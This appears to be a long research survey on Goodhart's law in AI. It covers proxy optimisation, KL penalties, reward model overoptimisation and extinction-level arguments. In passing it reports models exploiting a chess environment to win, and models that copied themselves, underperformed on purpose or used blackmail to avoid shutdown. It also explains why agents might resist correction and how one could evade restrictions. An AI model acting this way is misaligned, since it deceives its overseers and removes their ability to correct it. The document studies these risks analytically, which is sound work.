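Kwa and colleagues prove this for a wide class of distributions. Expected true value returns to its starting average if V has a finite mean, X is *subexponential* (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and V's tail is lighter than X's by a factor of more than t, meaning that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1. But expected true value grows without limit if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for normally distributed error, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit.

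They also simulated best-of-N selection, which draws N options and keeps the one with the highest score, for N up to 65,536. True value rose steadily with N when the error was normal, but with heavy-tailed error (lognormal or Student's t) it usually peaked at an N of around a hundred or a thousand and then declined.

### Useless or harmful?

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the starting average "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might take the result as proof that optimisation does no harm even in the worst case. The reply was that the name echoes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network trained on a new task loses its skill at an old one but doesn't become much worse than random.

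The reader was right about the theorem. If the error X is independent of true value, the chance that a state with true value v passes the threshold t is P(X ≥ t − v), which never falls as v rises. Selection therefore never favours worse states over better ones, and expected true value can't drop below its starting average. A result below that average requires some dependence between error and true value, as the reply acknowledged.

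Whether the starting average is harmless depends on what is being averaged. For a language model, it is the quality of the answers before the extra training, so ending there means the training has achieved nothing. For an agent that can put the world into any physically possible state, it may be the value of a random state, which is probably close to zero. The reply also made this point and suggested that irreversibly putting the world into a random state would be a global catastrophe.

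### Why a penalty on divergence fails

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Marklund and colleagues use in their information bound. For a language model's outputs, it is

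D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of output x under the new model and the base model.

Kwa and colleagues show that this KL penalty fails if the base model's scores have a heavy tail. For any target M and any ε above zero, some new model has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε. The proof raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for a fixed c. This adds at least about c to the average score, since each of those scores is larger than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(c / (t · P(X > t))), which shrinks to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy.

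The table shows the penalty for c = 10, in natural-logarithm units. The average score rises by about 15 in the power-law case and about 10 in the exponential case, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

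If the tail follows a power law, the model can achieve the same gain in score with almost no KL divergence by producing ever rarer and more extreme outputs. This doesn't work with an exponential tail, because the KL divergence required never gets close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the tail is light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score.

That second result also limits the loss of true value. If true value has light tails in both directions, a model with a KL divergence near zero from the base model must have almost the same expected true value, even though its proxy score is enormous.

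Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, attribute the failure to the way KL divergence averages over outputs. An output that becomes a billion times more likely adds little to the penalty if it is still rare. They study Rényi divergence, which raises the ratio P(x)/Q(x) to a power before averaging. In the power-law example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2 at a threshold of 100 and 18.4 at a million, so more extreme outputs incur a larger penalty. Their guarantee requires tails lighter than a power law. It limits how far the proxy score can rise but doesn't establish that true value rises with it.

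Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which could let true value grow, than to find the harmless but useless model. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do.

To test this case, they trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a proxy that added a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its answers consisted largely of "the", and the proxy score passed a billion. The experiment shows that this can happen in real training, but not that ordinary reward models have such an error.

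### Benign, weak and strong regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify outcomes by the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring fraction of states, as that fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation is near zero, strong if it is negative, and infinite if expected true value tends to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead call it weak if expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum and strong if it tends to its minimum, and they add two milder regimes:

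- **No Goodhart:** the correlation stays positive, and expected true value tends to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation tends to zero, but expected true value still tends to its maximum.

Read literally, their definition of the weak regime includes every strong case. The table applies the two schemes to cases from the two papers.

| True value and error | Expected true value under strict selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
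|---|---|---|---|
| Both power laws, independent, true value heavier | Grows without limit | None | No Goodhart |
| Both normal, independent | Grows without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform value, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform value, independent power-law error | Peaks, then returns to its start | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential value, large errors where value is low | Falls to zero, its minimum | Not covered | Strong |
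| Value with no lower limit, heaviest error tails in the worst states | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

The uniform case with power-law error has a different label in each paper. A negative correlation can arise there even though the error is independent, because when power-law error exceeds a high threshold, the excess tends to be proportional to the threshold. At t = 10 in the earlier example, passing states worth 0 have an average score of 15, and passing states worth 1 have an average score of 14.5. Since the worse states score higher on average, a stricter threshold removes the better ones faster.

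El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate from this that if the proxy's overall correlation with true value is 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 per cent may already be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to power-law error with a bounded goal. When true value also followed a power law, but with a lighter tail than the error, they found harm only among roughly the top one in four million.

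In the last two rows, true value and error depend on each other. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the average true value is 1 across all states, but with one choice of parameters (η = 1 and b = 3), it drops to about 0.0001 among states that score above 100. It drops faster when the error has a lighter tail. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite case, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, so someone who checked only those two statistics would see no warning.

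### Is the strong regime the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They describe the outlook as worsening as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to that of true value. They consider the strong regime a "plausible default" because human preferences are complex and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions and that nobody can measure the error's tail, since nobody can write down the true value function.

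Maier and colleagues' summary is a useful guide to the role of tails, but it treats two questions as one. If the error is independent of true value, a heavier tail can at worst make optimising the proxy useless. For true value to fall to minus infinity, which they present as a further possibility within the strong regime, the error must depend on true value. So even if they are right that the error usually has the heavier tail, it doesn't follow that a system's behaviour will become steadily more opposed to what its developers intended. We also can't infer that the tail is heavy from not knowing its shape.

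A light tail does not guarantee safety either. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between true value and error doesn't change the outcome when both have light tails, but they prove this only when the two are jointly normal and true value has the larger variance. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample outside that case. True value is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for states worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Selecting for a high proxy value then favours mediocre states with large positive errors over excellent states, so expected true value stops growing. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but it is 1, because states worth close to 1 need slightly less error to reach the same proxy value.

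This case becomes harmful if only the states worth between −3 and −2, about 2 per cent of the total, have the large error.

| Score threshold t | Share of states selected | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 700 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 300,000 | −1.6 |

As the threshold rises further, expected true value approaches −2, below its starting average of 0. This happens even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, and the proxy's overall correlation with true value is 0.96. The proxy is accurate nearly everywhere but badly overrates a few bad states, as in the thin-spike case of Cross and colleagues' continuous model.

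Selection lowers expected true value below its level before selection exactly when passing the threshold is negatively correlated with true value. If the score is V + X, true value plus error, this requires large positive errors to be concentrated among the worse states. An overall correlation can't rule that out, because it mostly reflects ordinary states.

### How competition creates the harmful relation

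Several readers of Thomas and Kwa's post thought independence was the least realistic assumption. One pointed out that a smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy human, but not in a world with far more lifeless imitations than people. The same reader expected that if a proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation, a human judge's errors would be quite different from random noise.

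Competition for resources produces dependence without any deception. If true value is happiness plus beauty and the proxy counts only happiness, then the error is

X = U − V = happiness − (happiness + beauty) = −beauty

In Neth's example, happiness and beauty share a budget, and every unit of beauty lost adds one unit of error. If the floor for beauty is −10, moving from the best state to the one the agent chooses raises happiness by only about 1 but raises the error from −3.32 to 10.

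The initial probabilities make little difference here, because every feasible state that meets the happiness threshold of 4.3 has beauty below −1.7 and a true value of at most 2.6. The error can't exceed 10, so it has no heavy tail. The harm comes from the budget, which ties the highest scores to the largest losses. This mechanism supports Maier and colleagues' conclusion better than the argument from tails does, provided that the omitted attributes compete with the counted ones.

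A system can also create dependence by changing the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy estimated users' satisfaction correctly except that it underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as an illustration, not as strong evidence about real recommenders.

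### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores were approximately normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. On random sequences of tokens (words or word fragments), the Pythia model's scores also looked normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous.

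Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. If Llama produced that sequence 1 per cent of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, while the KL divergence would be 13.35. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, large gains require almost no divergence.

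These measurements are of the total score, because the error can't be observed separately. A light-tailed total suggests a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error would have to be cancelled by an equally heavy tail in the value. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the reward models were small by current standards.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report that commonly used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for. For some experiments, they therefore made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially. In others, they attacked the reward models with adversarial token sequences, and the models' own vulnerabilities produced heavy-tailed rewards. The tail of a model's rewards therefore depends on the text being scored, and a tail measured on ordinary text may differ from the tail on text that an optimiser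 finds.

Experiments with small reward models have found that true performance eventually declines with more optimisation, which should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on true value, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer worse. They acknowledge that a better search might still find heavy tails, or that the models in those experiments might have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

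## Do the results carry over to actual AI systems?

Testing whether a language model's true performance falls as it optimises a reward model would normally take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as true value and trained smaller proxy reward models to predict which texts it would score higher. They could then compute both scores for any text and track the gold score as they optimised the proxy.

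### The gold-model experiments

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on up to 90,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer the gold model scored higher. They optimised each proxy by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, and by reinforcement learning, which changes it.

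Under both methods, the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and optimising them led to higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

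They show the size of the fall only in graphs, but it can be worked out from the formulas. With best-of-n sampling, the whole gain is gone at twice the distance at which the gold score peaked, and with reinforcement learning, at about 2.7 times that distance. If the peak for best-of-n sampling came at n = 1,000, the gain would vanish at about 50 billion samples per question, far beyond anything they tested.

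Losing the whole gain only brings the model back to its starting average. Beyond that point the score predicted by the formulas keeps falling, and Gao and colleagues describe an unbounded loss of utility in the limit. This can't be literally true of best-of-n sampling if answers have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many possible answers and the selected one can't score lower than the worst of them.

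Their appendix lists the answers that one proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers sampled | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A remark about stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

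Gao and colleagues point out that results for single questions are less regular than the averages. The last row also shows a weakness in the method, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, though most people would say the sponge is the right answer. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment can't detect harm that the gold model's scores don't reflect. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

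Their results also show that KL divergence from the starting model can measure optimisation within one method but not between methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, and its gold score peaked at a higher level.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the more capable model exploits the same proxy sooner. The larger model had less to gain from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They expect that their formulas could fail for systems that can.

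### Falling, flattening and other curves

True performance also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when true performance was measured by GPT-4's judgments.

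In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model got worse at legal reasoning after being trained for it. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with the higher reward. The proxy reward rose during training, while a true reward based on accuracy stayed near zero. On 320 examples not used in training, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

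The decline began early. On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy was 50 per cent at step 15 of 476, 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, so anyone planning to stop at a peak would have had little time to find one.

A reward model can pick up such a fault by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that evaluators with stronger reasoning are not always harder to exploit.

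But true performance doesn't always fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy ranks answers in the same order as their true value, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe four ways true performance can change: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

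True performance can also stay level while the proxy improves. The same paper reports an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which changing a prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The gain came from imitating wording, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The measure was no longer informative, but the only loss was the effort spent.

How high true performance can rise depends on how much people have told the system about their preferences. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They derive an upper limit on the average gain in true value:

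gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL divergence from the starting model, σ is the standard deviation of true value among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

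Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, which accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the results for that proxy give little reason to prefer either. With both, the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. They have not yet tested the formula with human judgements or by training a language model on the proxy.

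Their proof includes a proxy that can't be overoptimised, which scores each answer by its expected true value given all the comparisons. Under their assumptions, the expected true value of whatever the agent selects equals its expected proxy score, so raising the proxy never lowers true value on average. True value levels off once the comparisons provide no more information. A reward model fitted to limited data isn't guaranteed to have this property, since it may give high scores to answers it has learned almost nothing about.

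Aouad and colleagues use a model that closely resembles the one from which Marklund and colleagues derive their information bound, but in it a lack of information about true value does much less harm. An agent whose proxy contains no such information does as well as the starting model, because an arbitrary answer is worth as much on average as any other. Marklund and colleagues have in mind a world where arbitrary optimisation destroys something valuable that already exists. Aouad and colleagues' model fits a chatbot choosing among its usual answers, while Marklund and colleagues' fits an agent that can rearrange a power grid. Experiments with chatbots provide little evidence about the second case.

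### From a lower score to a catastrophe

These experiments show that proxies and true value can diverge in trained systems. The legal model ended up worse than it started, but the outcome was far from the worst possible state of the world. Its errors were wrong answers to test questions, and its developers could restore the earlier version.

In a small enough environment, optimising a proxy can destroy all the value at stake. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they had inferred that they would lose a legal game. A win obtained this way is worth nothing as chess, but nothing outside the game was at stake.

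Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, but they expect the harm to grow as systems become more capable. The experiments can't settle this, because the worst outcome they can produce is a bad answer with a low gold score, while a more capable system might do more harm with the same proxy. But they do make it hard to assume that a proxy which is accurate on ordinary answers will remain accurate on the answers that optimisation selects.

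### Do trained systems maximise anything?

Best-of-n sampling meets Cross and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, with n as the optimising power, as long as we count only answers that the language model can produce. The common objection to the theorems, that neural networks are not maximisers, therefore fails for this procedure. The reward model and the selection rule do the maximising, so the language model needs no goals.

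Reinforcement learning is a different matter. Maier and colleagues give the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* to the belief that a trained system actually satisfies the objective its developers trained it on. They argue that the belief is almost always false, for three reasons:

- **Approximation error.** A network of limited size may be unable to represent the best possible behaviour.
- **Estimation error.** Developers train on a finite sample of situations, which differs from the situations the system will meet.
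- **Optimisation error.** Training stops before it has found the best settings for the network.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that fell well short of its objective. Its developers rewarded it only for correct final answers, and the reward levelled off around step 2,000, below the result of a smaller published agent. The agent had kept a habit of answering from memory instead of searching. Training compared groups of answers to the same question, so the agent learned nothing from questions where the answers were all right or all wrong. The proxy was close to what the developers wanted, but the agent fell short because training didn't optimise the proxy far enough.

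Critics can use such cases to argue that the theorems don't describe trained systems. Maier and colleagues conclude instead that the gap between a system and its objective is another way its behaviour can depart from what people want. Who is right depends on the kind of error. A system that pursues its training objective incompetently may stop near the point where true value peaks, much as it would if its developers had stopped training early. But estimation error can produce a system that competently pursues a different objective.

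Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier trained on photographs of insects, most of which sat on leaves. The classifier learned to associate leaves with insects, so it may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. If an agent learns its goal in the same way, the training signal and the goal are different functions. The theorems could still apply, since the proxy is by definition whatever the agent maximises, but the developers would no longer know what the proxy is, and checking the training signal for errors would tell them little about it.

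A trained system may also have no such function, only a large set of habits that each respond to particular circumstances, without any ranking of world states behind them. The theorems would then not apply to it. Maier and colleagues think that training for general and independent work favours goal-directed behaviour, though they accept that its origin is only partly understood. They cite controlled experiments in which language models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, underperformed on purpose or resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Such behaviour is hard to explain as mere incompetence, but it shows only that a system pursued an aim in one scenario, not that it pursues a single fixed function everywhere.

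Maier and colleagues raise a similar doubt about humans. They note that people's choices systematically violate the axioms of expected utility, so even one person rarely has a coherent utility function. They infer that any approach based purely on maximisation must eventually fail. But they also use Goodhart's law to predict that the expected value of the true goal will fall, and without a coherent utility function there is no such expected value. Their warning therefore holds only in a weaker form, for outcomes that nearly everyone would rank below the present.

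### Would the goal stay fixed?

The theorems also assume that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues, who study fixed objectives, say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce. Their claim is about objectives, so it doesn't automatically extend to the systems that companies release. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which Marklund and colleagues count as a limit on capability. According to Maier and colleagues, training also passes through several stages with partly conflicting objectives, so it isn't obvious which objective the finished system would have.

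People can also retrain or replace a system after its release. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson reply in *Extinction Risks from AI* that if people keep adjusting a system according to their approval, the whole process can be described as maximising long-run human approval, which is again a fixed proxy. This reply is strongest for a system that plans across many rounds of correction, because a system that only tries to do well on its current task has no reason to influence what the next version will value.

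Defenders of the theorems add that a capable agent would resist correction. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. If people change an agent's goal, the agent will stop pursuing the old one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Maier and colleagues rely on this argument but note that the philosopher David Thorstad, and Southan, Ward and Semler, dispute that instrumental convergence is inevitable.

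The attribute, finite and continuous models can't show whether the results carry over to actual AI systems, because in each model the proxy is fixed by assumption and there is nobody who could change it.

### How much optimisation is physically possible?

No physical system can optimise without limit, but how much protection this gives depends on how the agent searches and what is wrong with its proxy.

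Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so each further unit of divergence requires 2.7 times as many samples. In the railway example with 20 two-way switches, the agent overrates a single disastrous setting out of 1,048,576. If it samples that many settings at random and picks the one it rates highest, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding the disaster. A computer could do this easily. With 100 switches, an agent that sampled a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years to reach the same chance.

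A search that builds on its own progress needs far less computation. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Such a search works when small improvements in the proxy lead towards its maximum. They don't lead to an isolated disaster that the proxy overrates, so the search loses its advantage there unless the agent can work out from the proxy's structure where the maximum lies. Physical limits therefore offer the most protection against errors like Cross and colleagues' thin spike.

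They offer less protection against an omitted attribute. Every small transfer of resources away from it raises the proxy score, so the agent finds the harmful direction immediately. The agent can also do harm before it fully maximises the proxy. In the recommender example, true value had already fallen from 18 to 16 when the proxy score was within about 1 per cent of its maximum. Physical limits rule out an infinite loss, but a finite loss could still be large enough for people to die.

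### What a model of extinction would have to contain

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model must include before it can inform anyone about the worst case. They define the weak version of **Extinction-level Goodhart's Law** as the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. It is "weak" because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation and doesn't predict that anyone will reach that limit. They take no position on whether it is true. Instead they set out a representative argument for it:

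1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions would not hold back a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers too many ways around them.

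They illustrate the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act for it, copy its program to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a way of manipulating people that nobody had foreseen.

A model can test an argument only if it contains what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues compare the case to a dispute over a rocket aimed at the Moon. If a critic says that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't show whether the critic is right. Applying the same reasoning to the argument about extinction, they arrive at five necessary conditions:

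- **Accuracy.** Whoever built the model must have tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the thing under study.
- **No ready-made human concepts.** The model can't treat things like "human" or "harm" as basic elements. A world in which the agent has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" fails.
- **A world that can come apart.** The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything. Gather Town, a virtual space for conferences, fails because its objects are inert.
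- **Extinction.** Some outcomes must represent it. A boat crash in the racing game CoastRunners doesn't count, even if one imagines that the captain dies.
- **Ways around restrictions.** The world must contain at least one of the following: other agents that respond flexibly, the means for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the world and not outside it, or processes unknown to the agent's designer.

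They separately require that a team of outstanding experts should be able to find nearly optimal strategies for the agent and prove them nearly optimal. A model without this property could still be useful for experiments, but not for rigorous theory.

Kovarik and colleagues don't grade the models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell or of Cross and colleagues. The verdicts in the next table follow from the models' definitions, and some are debatable.

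| Condition | Attribute model | Finite model | Continuous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Partly: resources are scarce | Hardly: states are an abstract list | Hardly: states obey no physical laws |
| No ready-made human concepts | No: well-being can be a basic quantity | No: each state simply has a value | Yes, if the coordinates are positions of atoms |
| A world that can come apart | Partly: attributes can fall, but the budget is fixed | No: states need not have parts | Yes: every coordinate can change |
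| Extinction | Possible, if a low level of some attribute represents it | Possible, if some state represents it | Possible, if some region represents it |
| Ways around restrictions | No | No | No |
| Experts can solve it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three models fail on restrictions because their agents face no obstacles that they could get around. In the finite and continuous models, unlimited optimisation reaches the proxy's top-ranked states by definition. In the attribute model, the budget and the floors limit the agent, but it cannot tamper with them. The models therefore assume the fourth step of the argument.

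Kovarik and colleagues say that meeting all five conditions is hard because each seems to make a model considerably more complex. The real world meets all five, but nobody could calculate an optimal strategy for it. Kovarik and colleagues also describe imaginary worlds that each fail only one of the four conditions drawn from the argument and are still too complex for experts to solve. A shooter game that contains the whole Earth and in which real people control the characters fails because its scenery is inert. A model of the Earth inside Minecraft fails because it offers no way around restrictions. A perfect simulation of an uninhabited part of the universe fails because nobody in it can die.

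The hypothesis is hard to test by experiment, because a direct test would mean building the kind of system that might cause extinction. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

That conclusion is more tentative than the paper's subtitle, *Invisible to Science?*, might suggest. The paper doesn't prove that a manageable model can't meet all five conditions; it only lists examples that don't. It also acknowledges that researchers could divide the question into parts and study each in a simpler model, as the existing theorems do. The results of Cross and colleagues address the first step of the argument by showing how little error in a proxy can be enough for disaster. The attribute theorem addresses the second by explaining why an agent takes resources from whatever its proxy leaves out.

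The argument needs all four steps, so refuting one in a simple model would defeat it, while confirming one would leave the other three open. But the steps are not fully independent, because how accurate a proxy has to be depends on which states the agent can reach. A model that includes the proxy but not the safeguards can't show how often an error would matter.

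## Does limiting or revising the optimisation prevent catastrophe?

The attribute theorems describe an agent that pursues one fixed proxy without limit or interruption. Possible remedies are to protect the omitted attributes, change the proxy as the world changes, or make the agent optimise less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the first two in the same paper as their theorems.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

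Suppose the agent can visit only states in which every omitted attribute keeps its starting level. Let the proxy be the true value function with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels. By Proposition 2, the proxy score then equals true value in every state the agent can visit, so raising the proxy score raises true value by the same amount. Theorem 1 depends on the agent lowering an omitted attribute to free resources, which the restriction prevents.

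In the recommender example, revenue and quality start at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6. Keeping diversity and well-being fixed uses 72 of the 100 units in the budget, so the agent can raise revenue and quality only to 3.74 each. The true value is then 19.48, close to the best possible 20. Without the restriction, the true value ends at 14.14.

The restriction also preserves a bad starting balance. If revenue and quality start at 7 and the other two at 1, the budget is already fully used and the agent can do nothing useful, so true value stays at 16.

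Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged. *Impact minimisation* is meant to avoid the need to list them by limiting change to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise the agent heavily for any difference between the world with the agent and the world without it. Such a penalty discourages improvements as well as damage. Someone also has to decide how to measure the difference, since a physically tiny change, such as moving a railway switch, can matter a great deal.

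### Changing the proxy along the way

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Checks alone don't guarantee that the person benefits. Between two checks, an agent could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and its proxy score would still rise. The best result the person can guarantee against such an agent is no gain, which they get by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

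They therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it moves to a state only if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy score while changing some attribute less and none more. An efficient recommender may still reduce diversity, but only if that allows more revenue or engagement.

The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where an extra unit of resources currently adds the most true value. If the proxy counts the J most sensitive attributes, and each is strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out, then by Theorem 3 there is a region around the current state where every efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. This is because the agent moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more. Sensitivities change gradually, so this remains true for small enough moves.

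The region may be small, so Proposition 4 also limits the agent's speed. If the agent changes the world by less than ε per unit of time and the person checks every δ units of time, the agent moves less than ε · δ between checks. True value is certain to improve if every state within that distance lies inside the safe region, so an agent that changes the world ten times as fast needs checks ten times as often to keep the same guarantee.

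This process can stop too early. Suppose the proxy may count two of the recommender's four attributes, and revenue, quality and diversity have all reached 4.5 while well-being is at 6.26. The first three are equally sensitive, so no two attributes are strictly more sensitive than the other two, and the theorem no longer applies. Moving resources away from well-being would still raise true value above its current 19.76.

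Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by combining the two remedies. At each check, the proxy counts only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the agent holds all the others fixed. From the original starting state, with each pair fully optimised in turn, the recommender does this:

| Check | Pair that the agent adjusts | New level of each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 18.00 |
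| 1 | Revenue and well-being | 5.24 | 19.49 |
| 2 | Quality and diversity | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| 3 | Quality and revenue | 5.00 | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity and well-being | 5.00 | 20.00 |

The process can stop only when the budget is full and all sensitivities are equal, because otherwise some trade would still help. Such a state is the best one if, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, true value is concave and cost is convex. This means roughly that marginal returns don't increase and marginal costs don't fall as attributes grow.

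### Neth's objection and his weaker rule

Neth replies that this remedy requires people to measure everything that matters, and that they use proxies because they can't. Any attribute may at some point become the most or least sensitive, so the designer needs a measure of each. Sensitivity is defined in terms of true value, so the designer has to measure that too.

This is awkward in the recommender example. If revenue and quality were at 6 and diversity and well-being at 3, the most sensitive attributes would be diversity and well-being, which the designer left out because they were hard to measure.

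The objection can be partly answered, because choosing the next proxy requires only a ranking of what matters most at present, which people can often give without knowing their whole value function. A patient may know, for example, that sleep is now a bigger problem than fitness. But the agent still needs a usable measure of sleep, and it cannot optimise an attribute that nobody can measure. Neth similarly argues that using several proxies at once helps only if at least one of them reflects the attribute that is being lost.

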